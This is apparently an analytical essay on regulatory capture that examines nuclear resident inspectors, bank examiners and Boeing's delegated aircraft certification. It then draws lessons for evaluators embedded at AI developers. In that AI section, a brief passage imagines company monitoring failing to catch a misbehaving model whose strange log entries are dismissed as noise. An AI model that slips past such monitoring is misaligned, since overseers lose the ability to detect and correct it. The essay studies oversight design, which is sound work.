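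The commissioners then raised the general limit to ten years. Safford (2025), the Commission's secretary, wrote in *Staff Requirements* that they did so because the posts were still hard to fill. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) attributed the difficulty to the old limit, which forced residents to move at least every seven years because they live near the plants they inspect. The staff told the Commission that existing safeguards were enough to detect any loss of objectivity during longer tours.

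A promotion at the same plant does not restart the ten years, and a resident who has left normally cannot return until they have spent at least four years in other assignments. The NRC has since extended the new limit to residents at fuel facilities.

Neither Hanson's comments nor the Commission's decision cites evidence on whether residents become more lenient after seven years. The change could still be right, because an empty post may well be worse than one held by somebody who has been there too long. But the commissioners asked the staff to assess only its effect on recruitment and retention, so the assessment will not show whether residents become more lenient in their eighth or ninth year.

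The other safeguards now matter more, and at least one of them did poorly in 2025. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) reported a red rating, the worst, on the NRC's measure of residents' "objectivity through diverse experience". Aird attributed the rating to the government shutdown late that year and expected it to recover in 2026. Seven resident offices also fell below 90% staffing, though this was better than in earlier years.

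### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressurised cooling water. The lining held and no accident followed, but resident inspectors had been on site the whole time the damage was growing.

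According to the NRC, heat and pressure can crack some metal parts in a reactor. Cooling water then seeps out and evaporates, leaving behind boric acid, which plants add to the water to help control the reactor. Under the right conditions, the acid corrodes the steel beneath it.

An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary, the task force blamed the NRC, the owner and the wider industry for failing to follow up on experience at other plants. It also blamed the owner for neglecting safety problems, and the NRC for failing to put together information it had or could have obtained. The inspectors, the company and the NRC's headquarters each failed separately, and not all of these failures look like capture.

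**What the residents missed.** During a refuelling shutdown at Davis-Besse in 2000, a resident inspector saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the reactor lid. GAO (2004), Congress's audit office, later reproduced that evidence in a report. Nobody at the NRC recognised what it meant, partly because the agency shared the industry's view of leaks. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry had concluded in 1993 that plants would notice a leak before it caused serious corrosion, and the NRC agreed. Anyone who believed this would have seen acid on the lid as a cleaning job for the plant.

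Plant staff seem to have seen it the same way. Working notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that several people helped clean the lid without raising concerns, and that a former vice president had not considered the acid important. A problem report from 1996 became one of the plant's ten oldest open reports before anyone resolved it.

This failure does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires the company to have intended and caused the shift. The resident saw the evidence, and there is no sign that the company talked anyone out of pursuing it. Wei and colleagues' looser test requires only industry influence through an identifiable mechanism, and the 1993 analysis arguably qualifies. But the industry had little to gain from ruined reactors, so an honest mistake seems more likely. The tour limit would probably not have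 helped, because a new resident would have arrived with the same belief. A visitor who knew of corrosion elsewhere might have done better, although only two similar cases had occurred, both in 1987.

In 2001, after other plants had found cracks, the NRC asked FirstEnergy how well it had inspected the lid, and the company gave a misleading account. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. The intent is clear, but "fraud" describes this better than "capture", because the officials asked the right question and got a false answer. Wei and colleagues do count withholding information as a channel of influence, so by their test the deception could qualify as capture if it changed the NRC's decision. The deception worked because of information dependence, since the NRC could not look at the lid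 properly while the reactor was running and had to rely on the company's description of earlier inspections.

NRC staff were worried enough to draft an order to shut the plant down. FirstEnergy resisted, claiming that the reactor could run safely until a planned shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC headquarters shelved the order and accepted a shutdown on 16 February instead, according to NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power. The NRC's Inspector General later reported that headquarters had acted largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. The officials responsible defended the decision on safety grounds.

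If the Inspector General was right, this case comes closest to capture. The company pressed for a later date, the agency moved towards it, and the public bore the extra risk. But it was a single decision, and Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires industry to direct regulation consistently or repeatedly. The officials were also relying partly on false information. They worked at headquarters, not at the plant, so rules on residents' friendships and years of service could not have prevented the decision.

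After the damage was discovered, the task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The task force had criticized the NRC for failing to put information together, yet since 2005 the manual has told inspectors to leave the tracking of minor problems to the plant's own system. Inspectors may include minor problems in a review of trends twice a year. The rule saves their time for serious matters, but at Davis-Besse a warning went unaddressed in the plant's own system for years.

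### Less inspection since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC as part of a plan to increase American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, had already pushed the agency towards more efficient oversight. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a new inspection programme. The programme, savings from 2025 and planned changes to security inspection together cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC staff called their proposal the most substantial change since the current oversight process began in 2000.

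Every plant still gets at least two residents. The savings come partly from fewer regional inspections, which the residents' presence is supposed to make less necessary, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). In 2025, the NRC also began guiding inspectors to complete only the minimum number of checks in each procedure, instead of the somewhat higher number they had previously aimed for, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

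A separate vote in April roughly halved the resources for security inspections, according to the NRC (2026). The agency has tested plants' guards with mock attacks since 1991. After 2028, its staff will instead watch one exercise that the plant runs itself, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticized the decision as a sign of growing political interference.

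The NRC argues mainly that plants have performed better since 2000 and that inspectors should concentrate on what matters most. This is a reasonable case for inspecting less, but the cuts fall partly on the visiting regional inspectors who could notice that a resident had grown lenient, just as residents may stay longer. The staff defended longer tours on the ground that other safeguards would catch a loss of objectivity, and regional inspection is arguably one of those safeguards.

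It will also be harder to tell from the record whether inspectors have become more lenient. The NRC has changed how it decides that a problem is more than minor, and expects fewer findings of very low safety significance as a result. A drop in findings could mean that the plants have improved, that inspectors are more lenient, or only that the NRC changed its criteria.

The cuts save the companies money, because the NRC bills each plant for the hours inspectors spend there. That alone does not prove capture, and the changes follow a law and a presidential order.

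Comparing what residents and visiting inspectors find at the same plants would help settle whether the NRC is keeping the right people. The agency's own reviews have mostly covered other questions. In 2014 the NRC Office of the Inspector General surveyed how well the agency supported its residents, and found the support generally sufficient but at times inconsistent. Before the 2026 cuts, the staff reviewed how many problems each inspection procedure had turned up. The manual calls on-site inspection more effective than remote inspection, but visiting inspectors also work on site.

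Counting findings is not a fair way to compare residents with specialists, because residents are there all year and look at everyday operations, while specialists come for a week or two to examine subjects such as radiation protection. It can also be hard to agree on what an inspector should have found. After a pipe leaked during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Inspector General criticised the NRC's inspections. The NRC staff replied that metal jacketing hid the corrosion and that inspectors could not reasonably have been expected to spot it.

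### What carries over to AI developers

People who want to copy the programme for AI could start with some of the NRC's routines that would suit evaluators inside a developer. An evaluator could make checks at times the company cannot predict and talk several times a week to a manager who works elsewhere. That manager could occasionally sit in on meetings to see whether the evaluator still asks for original logs. None of this needs a new law, but the developer would have to agree to let the manager in.

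A week a year at another site would be harder to arrange for inspectors at AI developers. The NRC has dozens of plants to choose from, and the details of one company's pump repairs are seldom valuable to another. There are only a few leading AI developers, and each has reason to guard its research from the others.

Nuclear inspectors can also appeal to agreed limits. If a plant's licence sets a maximum leak rate, a resident inspector can compare the reading with that limit, and the engineer's reputation or charm does not affect the comparison. AI developers have few such limits. An evaluator who objects to a release may first have to persuade the company that the test result indicates a danger, and status and shared beliefs count for much more in that kind of argument.

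A reactor changes slowly enough for a resident inspector's knowledge of it to stay useful for years. At an AI developer, the model an evaluator studied in spring may be gone by autumn, so a tour limit of seven or ten years would be almost meaningless. Rotating evaluators after a year or so would lose less knowledge of the models, because that knowledge soon goes out of date, but would still lose knowledge of the company's people and internal systems.

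Davis-Besse also shows the danger of relying on agreed limits alone. The NRC had limits, legal powers and inspectors on site, and it still missed the corrosion because it shared a mistaken belief with the industry. A developer and its evaluator might likewise both assume that the company's monitoring will catch a misbehaving model before it does harm, and they would then dismiss strange log entries as noise. Replacing the evaluator with a colleague who has the same training might not help, so at least some of the people checking the work should doubt the assumption.

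An evaluator who recognises the danger still needs somebody with the power to act on it. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse that their superiors could have issued, but a private evaluator's superiors have no power to issue such an order.

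## Examiners stationed in American banks

Lenient inspection is harder to spot at a bank than at a nuclear plant, where an inspector can compare a leak with the limit in the plant's licence. Bank examiners enforce some fixed limits too, such as minimum capital, but they spend much of their time judging whether a bank's managers understand the risks they are taking. Two competent examiners can disagree about that, and outsiders rarely learn when they do.

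### Dedicated teams

The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, many of which belong to those companies, so the largest banking groups have examiners from both agencies. The OCC had about 720 examiners for large banks in 2018, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). The Fed's Board of Governors in Washington holds the legal authority, but regional Reserve Banks do the daily supervision. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York matters most, because its district contained 12 of the 16 largest and most complex firms under Fed supervision in 2015.

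*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015), a paper by six New York Fed economists, describes this work using internal records and talks with supervisors. The team for each of the largest firms had the equivalent of 9 to 21 full-time staff, with an average of 13. Specialists in risks such as bad loans or a shortage of cash added about nine more. A senior officer leads the team and deals with the bank's chief executive and directors. Financial analysts meet the chief financial officer, and other examiners meet the heads of the main businesses. Examiners therefore have regular counterparts inside the bank, and may see them more often than they see most colleagues at their own agency.

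Most of the examiners' work is what the Fed calls continuous monitoring. They meet managers, read internal reports and ask how the bank reached its decisions. They often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. If something looks wrong, they can ask for special data, test individual transactions or open a formal examination.

Examiners can demand any report the bank produces, but they receive far more than they can study closely. Eisenbach and colleagues write that much of the review of regular reports consists of looking for changes. An examiner who works this way may miss a risk that has been there all along. The legal power to demand documents does little to solve this problem, because examiners must first know that a document might matter.

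### Confidential findings

When examiners find a weakness, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the bank's directors fix it within a reasonable time. If the problem is urgent, they issue a "matter requiring immediate attention". The Fed keeps both kinds of notice confidential, along with the agreements that are the next step up. The most severe step is a formal action, such as a fine or cease-and-desist order, and the Fed publishes most of these.

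| Action by the New York Fed against its largest firms, January 2011 to November 2014 | Approximate number | Usually public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matters requiring attention | 1,340 | No |
| Matters requiring immediate attention | 160 | No |
| Confidential agreements | 20 | No |
| Formal actions | 20 | Yes |

Based on these figures from Eisenbach and colleagues, the public could normally have learned of about one action in 77. Secrecy encourages bankers to talk more freely to examiners and can keep news of a serious weakness from starting a run on the bank. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing what examiners found with what the agency did about it.

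Supervisors have a lot of discretion over what comes next, and can impose a severe penalty at once or give the bank more time. Matters requiring attention that banks had resolved by late 2014 had taken an average of 1.4 years to resolve, and about 660 others had been open for an average of 1.7 years. It is hard to tell from the dates alone whether an examiner is being patient or has stopped pressing the bank, because some fixes, such as replacing computer systems, can easily take years.

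### The Beim report

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, commissioned a study of what it should learn from the financial crisis. He chose David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School who had advised the New York Fed before. Beim (2014) told the Senate that his earlier study had urged examiners to start with each bank's strategy for making money and the risks that came with it.

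Beim interviewed people inside the New York Fed, and later said it had placed no restrictions on him. A ProPublica investigation, republished by Common Dreams (2014), described his 27-page report. Beim found that managers sought consensus and put findings through layers of vetting that weakened them. Examiners were afraid to make mistakes or contradict their superiors. Some people thought supervisors deferred too much to banks, and so were less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor told Beim he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

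Bloomberg News reported that examiners posted inside banks relied on good relationships to do their work and often thought that avoiding confrontation helped. This fits Kwak's account of cultural capture, but much of what Beim described happened inside the New York Fed itself. An examiner who fears contradicting a manager may drop a finding even without sympathy for the bank. Moving that examiner to another building or bank would not help if the same manager still reviewed the work.

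The report has limits as evidence. Beim's interviewees were looking back on a disaster, and some may have found it easier to blame the culture than to admit they had not seen the danger. He also did not compare the New York Fed with a second regulator, so he could not show that deference, rather than ignorance, had caused its failures. Still, the staff were criticising their own employer to a consultant its president had hired, which gives their complaints some weight.

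Beim later told Congress that the New York Fed had suffered from weak regulatory capture, because it deferred to banks instead of strictly enforcing requirements. Carpenter and Moss's stricter test for capture would require evidence that the banks had intended and caused this deference. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) notes that test but also examines other threats to supervisors' independence, on the ground that the public can be harmed even if the industry did nothing. That approach seems better for an agency designing safeguards.

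### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

The New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011 and recruited more specialists from outside. In October it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked in compliance at several banks, and placed her at Goldman Sachs to examine how the bank handled conflicts of interest. In one well-known case, Goldman had advised the energy company El Paso on its sale to Kinder Morgan while owning a large stake in Kinder Morgan.

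Segarra concluded that Goldman lacked the kind of firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy that Fed guidance called for. According to her lawsuit, other legal and compliance specialists at the New York Fed supported her conclusion. Michael Silva, who led the team at Goldman, disagreed and pointed to the provisions on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct. Segarra alleged that Silva and his deputy pressed her to change her finding and that she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, less than seven months after she started.

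She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. In September 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts. Some concerned a deal in which Goldman would hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, helping it meet a capital requirement. Silva told colleagues he thought the deal was legal but shady. The team raised it with Goldman only mildly, and afterwards one member worried that pressing harder would discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future.

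The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. At a Senate hearing that November (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*), senators also raised reports by former employees about the New York Fed's other examination teams. Dudley told the committee that a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a policeman on the beat, making sure that an institution is run so that it will not catch fire.

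Segarra's supporters believe she did what Beim had recommended and lost her job for it. She was new, had outside expertise and would not soften a finding to reach agreement. The Santander recordings strengthen their case because they do not depend on her account of her own performance. The recordings show experienced officials acting as if Goldman might stop talking to them, although they had the legal power to demand answers.

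The other reading is that she and her managers had an ordinary professional disagreement. Goldman had written statements on conflicts of interest, so a manager could honestly think it more accurate to tell the bank that its policy was inadequate than that it had none. Managers had also criticised her manner towards colleagues. The broadcast used only a small part of the 46 hours of recordings. A cautious approach to the Santander deal could have been sensible, because Silva believed the deal was legal.

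Both readings could be partly right. The recordings are good evidence that staff on at least this team still feared confrontation after the reorganisation. They are weaker evidence of capture, because they do not show Goldman asking anyone to overrule or dismiss her.

The courts did not decide who was right. Segarra sued in October 2013 under a law that protects employees of bank regulators who report possible violations of a law or regulation. In April 2014 the judge ruled that the law did not protect her because the Fed guidance she relied on was only advisory. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* also records the dismissal, which an appeals court upheld in 2015. The ruling is a problem for supervision in general because examiners mostly report unsound practices rather than illegal ones, and the law may not protect an examiner who insists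 that a lawful practice is dangerous.

### Leaving the bank's offices

For years the New York Fed's teams worked in separate, locked areas inside the banks. This gave them easy access to senior managers and internal computer systems. Once they could access those systems remotely, the New York Fed began moving the teams back to its own offices, partly to make them more independent and partly to help them share information. Eisenbach and colleagues report that examiners responsible for the largest firms had spent about 90% of their hours on site over the previous decade, but only about 55% by 2014.

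The OCC also planned to move its examiners out, but its new head, Joseph Otting, dropped the plan in December 2017, according to American Banker. The two agencies therefore made different choices for many of the same banking groups. A simple comparison between them would still prove little about whether leaving a bank's offices makes examiners stricter, because the agencies also differ in their powers and staff, and their findings are confidential.

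Examiners who move out of a bank's offices have fewer chance meetings in corridors and fewer lunches with bankers. The move has less effect on scheduled meetings, which examiners still attend every week, and no effect on the reports, which the bank still writes.

### Rotation and the cooling-off period

The Board of Governors requires the heads of supervisory teams to switch to supervising a different firm at least every five years, with extensions in special circumstances. The New York Fed applies the same limit to everyone on its teams. GAO (2019) describes a similar five-year rule for the OCC's lead examiners at large banks.

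The limit may have made little difference for team heads. Eisenbach and colleagues calculated that from 2000 onwards, those at the largest firms in New York stayed for about 2.3 years on average. Deference evidently didn't require long postings, and the supervisor who spoke to Beim thought it set in within three weeks. If he was right, new examiners pick up the team's habits soon after arriving, before friendships with bankers could explain them, and rotating one person at a time into a deferential team would do little to prevent this.

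Congress created the cooling-off period in 2004, after an OCC examiner who had overseen Riggs Bank went to work for it. For a year after leaving the agency, a senior examiner may not take a paid job with any bank they had main responsibility for during at least two months of their final year. Anyone who breaks the rule risks a fine of up to $250,000, a ban of up to five years from the banking industry, or both. The Fed later extended the restriction to more of its senior staff.

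A one-year ban is short compared with a career. In the earlier invented example, an honest report cost the inspector $700,000 because it reduced the chance of a well-paid five-year job. A ban that removed one of the five years would lower that cost to $560,000. At a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty needed to deter silence would fall only from $14 million to $11.2 million. The ban also lets a senior examiner join a rival bank the next day, though a rival has less reason to mind that the examiner was strict with its competitor.

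Staff below the senior ranks can usually move to a bank without a waiting period. American Banker reported that a former Goldman employee, who had earlier worked at the New York Fed, admitted to illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend there. A longer ban would have delayed his move to Goldman but would not have prevented contact with his friend.

### Decisions by committee

Since 2010 the Fed has coordinated supervision of the largest firms through a national committee of senior officials. Its operating committee sets priorities, approves the firms' ratings and reviews the more serious findings. Examiners assigned to a bank make proposals, but the final say belongs to people who do not meet the bank's executives every week. In terms of Tirole's model, a bank gains less by winning over an examiner who cannot settle the matter alone. GAO recommends layers of review for roughly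 this reason.

But Beim had blamed layers of vetting for weakening findings. Whether another layer makes a report stricter depends on who the reviewers are and what they can change. A distant reviewer may be less attached to the bank than the team is, but also knows less about it. That makes it easier to ask for more proof than to argue that a mild finding should be harsher. A written record can reduce the risk that review weakens findings. If examiners have to record what they first proposed and reviewers have to explain their changes, a later auditor can count how often the changes favoured the bank.

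Horizontal examinations, which study one issue at several banks at once, offer a different kind of check. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that about half of the teams' work involved more than one firm. In the largest exercise, the Fed reviewed the capital plans of 31 firms every year and could stop a firm with a poor plan from paying dividends. An examiner who has come to accept one bank's explanation for a risky practice may reconsider after learning that its competitors gave the practice up. But the comparison is less useful if the examination tests for the wrong risk. The Fed's 2022 stress test, a simulated crisis, assumed a deep recession with short-term interest rates near zero, but the next serious trouble came from rising rates.

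### What the auditors found missing

GAO reviewed the Fed's safeguards against capture in 2017 and the OCC's in 2019. For the second review, it interviewed 69 people who supervised large banks. In both reviews, GAO examined whether the agency's procedures would prevent or reveal capture, but did not try to establish whether the agency had been captured.

The Fed said it had policies to address the risks of the revolving door, but it did not systematically record where supervisory staff had worked before or where they went next. The OCC had declared capture a risk to the whole agency but measured it only by the tone of its media coverage and the rotation of its examiners. Its examination teams did not have to record discussions with bankers that influenced important decisions, and they had to delete drafts of key documents, which would have left little written evidence of whether a bank had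 talked its examiners out of a finding.

| Agency | Weakness | What the agency did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fed | No systematic records of staff's earlier and later employers | By 2024 it recorded both, though departing staff need not say where they are going |
| Fed | No final guidance for the Reserve Banks that supervise the largest firms | Finished a common manual by early 2021 |
| OCC | Missing records of deliberations, drafts and talks with banks | By 2022 examiners had to record why a proposed finding did not reach the final letter |
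| OCC | No check for conflicts of interest when it chooses an examination team | Disagreed at first, then reported a delay in October 2024; still open |
| OCC | No tracking of informal recommendations to banks | Disagreed; still open |

GAO has closed all six of its recommendations to the Fed as implemented. The OCC accepted only one of the nine it received, rejected five and took no position on three, but GAO has since closed seven. The new record of dropped findings is probably the most useful change, because it leaves evidence of disputes like the one Segarra had with her managers. One remaining gap is that the OCC does not track examiners' informal recommendations to banks or count how often they replace formal findings, which would oblige the bank to act.

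All of this concerns procedures. An agency could satisfy every recommendation and still defer to banks, and neither review measured whether examiners became stricter.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. That April, the Fed published a review led by Michael Barr, its Vice Chair for Supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but also the Fed's own supervisors. With it, the Fed released letters and ratings that it normally keeps confidential.

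The examiners had found many problems at the bank, which had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors rated its management satisfactory until the summer of 2022, despite repeated signs of poor risk management. They then began work on a confidential agreement to make the bank correct its weaknesses, but had not finished it seven months later. They were also slow to recognise how exposed the bank was to rising interest rates, and did not plan a finding on this until late 2022.

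Capture is one possible explanation. Greg Becker, the bank's chief executive, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, whose staff supervised his bank. However, Reserve Bank directors have no role in supervision, and Barr's review did not report that Becker had influenced the examiners. The examiners also kept issuing findings, which they would probably not have done if they had adopted the bank's view of itself. At most, they may have trusted its promises to improve for too long.

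Weak supervisory procedures explain more. The bank's assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it moved from one supervisory group to another as it grew. The new group needed time to learn about the bank and was reluctant to downgrade it quickly. The Fed also lacked clear rules on when to take stronger action over an unresolved finding. GAO's *Bank Supervision* had recommended in 2019 that the Fed update its guidelines for escalating concerns, but the Fed had not done so when the bank failed.

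According to Barr, policy set above the supervisors also mattered. A 2018 law and the Fed's later rules had relaxed requirements for banks of this size. Supervisors told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, although no written policy required this. Randal Quarles, who had led supervision at the Fed during most of that period, disputed this explanation. Barr had an interest in finding fault with his predecessor's policies, but the staff's accounts fit the slow pace of escalation.

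On this evidence, process and policy explain more of the delay at Silicon Valley Bank than capture of its examiners does. Banks had lobbied for the 2018 law, which could reflect their influence, but that would be capture of legislation rather than of examiners.

### Changes since 2025

Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025, drew a different lesson from the failure. In a memorandum the Fed published that November, she told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to let processes, procedures and documentation distract them. The Fed also planned to cut its supervision and regulation staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026, from nearly 500 to about 350.

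In October 2025, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed that examiners issue a matter requiring attention only for a violation of banking law or a practice that could be expected to do material harm to the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund. The agencies had also stopped examining banks for "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity would hurt a bank. Under a Fed rule that took effect in early 2026, a large firm with a deficient grade in one of its three rating categories can still count as well managed, and so remain free to expand. Previously, one deficient grade was enough to lose that status.

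Silicon Valley Bank's failure is evidence for both sides. Many of the bank's 31 findings concerned governance and risk controls, but it failed because of a mismatch between long-term bonds and deposits that customers could withdraw at once. Bowman's supporters can argue that examiners with fewer procedural complaints to pursue would have dealt with the mismatch sooner. But poor controls were part of the reason the bank's managers let it grow. Examiners would also need more proof before acting under a rule that made them wait until material financial harm was likely, and Barr's interviewees said that the demand for more proof had slowed them down.

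The changes also weaken an individual examiner's position. An examiner who suspects a problem but cannot yet show material harm now has less to threaten the bank with and depends more on its goodwill for evidence. If the number of findings falls, the decline will be as hard to interpret as one at nuclear plants.

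## Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the state

Engineers on Boeing's payroll gave much of the official approval for the 737 MAX, whereas even a bank examiner who depends on a bank's goodwill is paid by the government. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators then recorded in unusual detail how people check a company that employs and manages them.

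### Why the agency delegates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every airliner made in the United States. The manufacturer must show that the design meets each safety rule, and someone acting for the state must confirm that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate this task to qualified people outside the agency. The FAA has done so for more than 50 years, because it lacks the staff to do all the work itself and a manufacturer's engineers know the product better. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate.

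*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, states that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. On the 737 MAX, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft's approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep the new or critical ones. The percentages don't show whether it did, because one delegated task can matter more than all the others.

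### How Boeing's unit worked

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with an FAA official who oversaw their work. In 2005 the FAA created a programme that delegates authority to a company instead. The company sets up a unit of its own employees and, if it has enough experience, chooses the members with little FAA involvement.

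Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. Boeing appointed, paid and supervised them, and its managers and advisers passed most of the members' questions on to the FAA. The FAA had wanted these intermediaries partly because its specialists were receiving too many inquiries. An international review in 2019 found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That was about one engineer for every 60 unit members.

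A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives under the older system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought the newer system had lost that check. The FAA could still remove a unit member, but it rarely removed such representatives and was slow when it did. In one case under the older system, an engineer's appointment ended more than three years after the FAA first had concerns.

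### The software on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots could no longer recover.

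The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the safety documents for MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned the software so that it could push the nose down much further. Boeing did not submit certification documents on the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). But some people at the FAA knew about the change.

| FAA staff | Their job | What they knew of the redesign |
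| --- | --- | --- |
| Office overseeing Boeing | Supervised the unit, and had delegated the approval of MCAS to it | Learned of it only after the first crash |
| Group for pilot training | Decided what training pilots needed | Learned of it only after the first crash, having let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual |
| Test pilots | Flew the aircraft to check its handling | Knew in 2016, but did not tell the other offices |

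Some members of Boeing's unit had noticed problems with MCAS. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, one of them questioned whether MCAS should be able to activate repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments. Another member asked what a faulty sensor reading would do to MCAS, but colleagues largely dismissed the question. Several members also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. None of this reached the FAA, and no rule required the members to report it.

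These engineers were evidently competent enough to find the faults, and some were willing to object. But they raised their objections within Boeing, where colleagues could explain the problem away. The House committee believes that more direct contact with the FAA might have made the aircraft much safer. This is plausible but hard to prove, since the FAA's own test pilots knew of the redesign and still didn't alert their colleagues.

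In another case, a unit member helped Boeing avoid scrutiny. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a unit member approved. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee replied that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use. In January 2021 Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As at Davis-Besse, officials had depended on the company for facts that it did not give them.

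### Pressure on unit members

Boeing surveyed its unit in November 2016, at the height of the work on the 737 MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 members, roughly a third of the unit, took part. About 200 of them (39%) reported undue pressure, and 80% of that group had encountered it more than once. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Members blamed the pressure on heavy workloads, tight schedules, and confusion between their work for the FAA and their other role as Boeing's technical experts.

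The committee's report describes the 39% in one place as people who had experienced undue pressure and in another as people who had perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim. The members who did not reply may also have had different experiences. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting pressure. That is not very reassuring if nearly a third feared the consequences of using it.

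The FAA's own staff had doubts too. Between October 2019 and February 2020, a contractor surveyed all 7,147 employees of the FAA's safety organisation. Of the 1,814 who replied, 43% thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. In the service that certifies aircraft, 54% thought so, and 56% said that outside pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. The survey took place after the crashes, when the agency was under heavy criticism, which probably made the answers more negative.

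The FAA had found problems in Boeing's unit well before then. A 2015 settlement with Boeing required the two most senior people in the unit to stop advocating for the company. In November 2018, the FAA took formal action over pressure on unit members at several Boeing sites, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure, as Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported. The sum was small for a company with a gross profit of nearly $20 billion in 2018.

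In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing's unit was not structured to ensure its members' independence. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX. Stricter compliance would therefore not have been enough, because the process itself was inadequate.

### Managers who overruled their engineers

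The House committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture". Its best evidence concerns the FAA's own managers rather than the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the agency.

- **Batteries on the 787.** An FAA engineer proposed a steel container around the aircraft's lithium batteries, according to a former colleague. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's unit, which decided against it. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and required a container.
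- **Rudder cable on the 737 MAX.** At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, objected that fragments from a broken engine could damage the cable. Senior managers approved the design anyway.
- **Lightning protection on the 787.** Boeing stopped putting copper foil on part of the wings and built about 40 sets without it before getting approval. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision.

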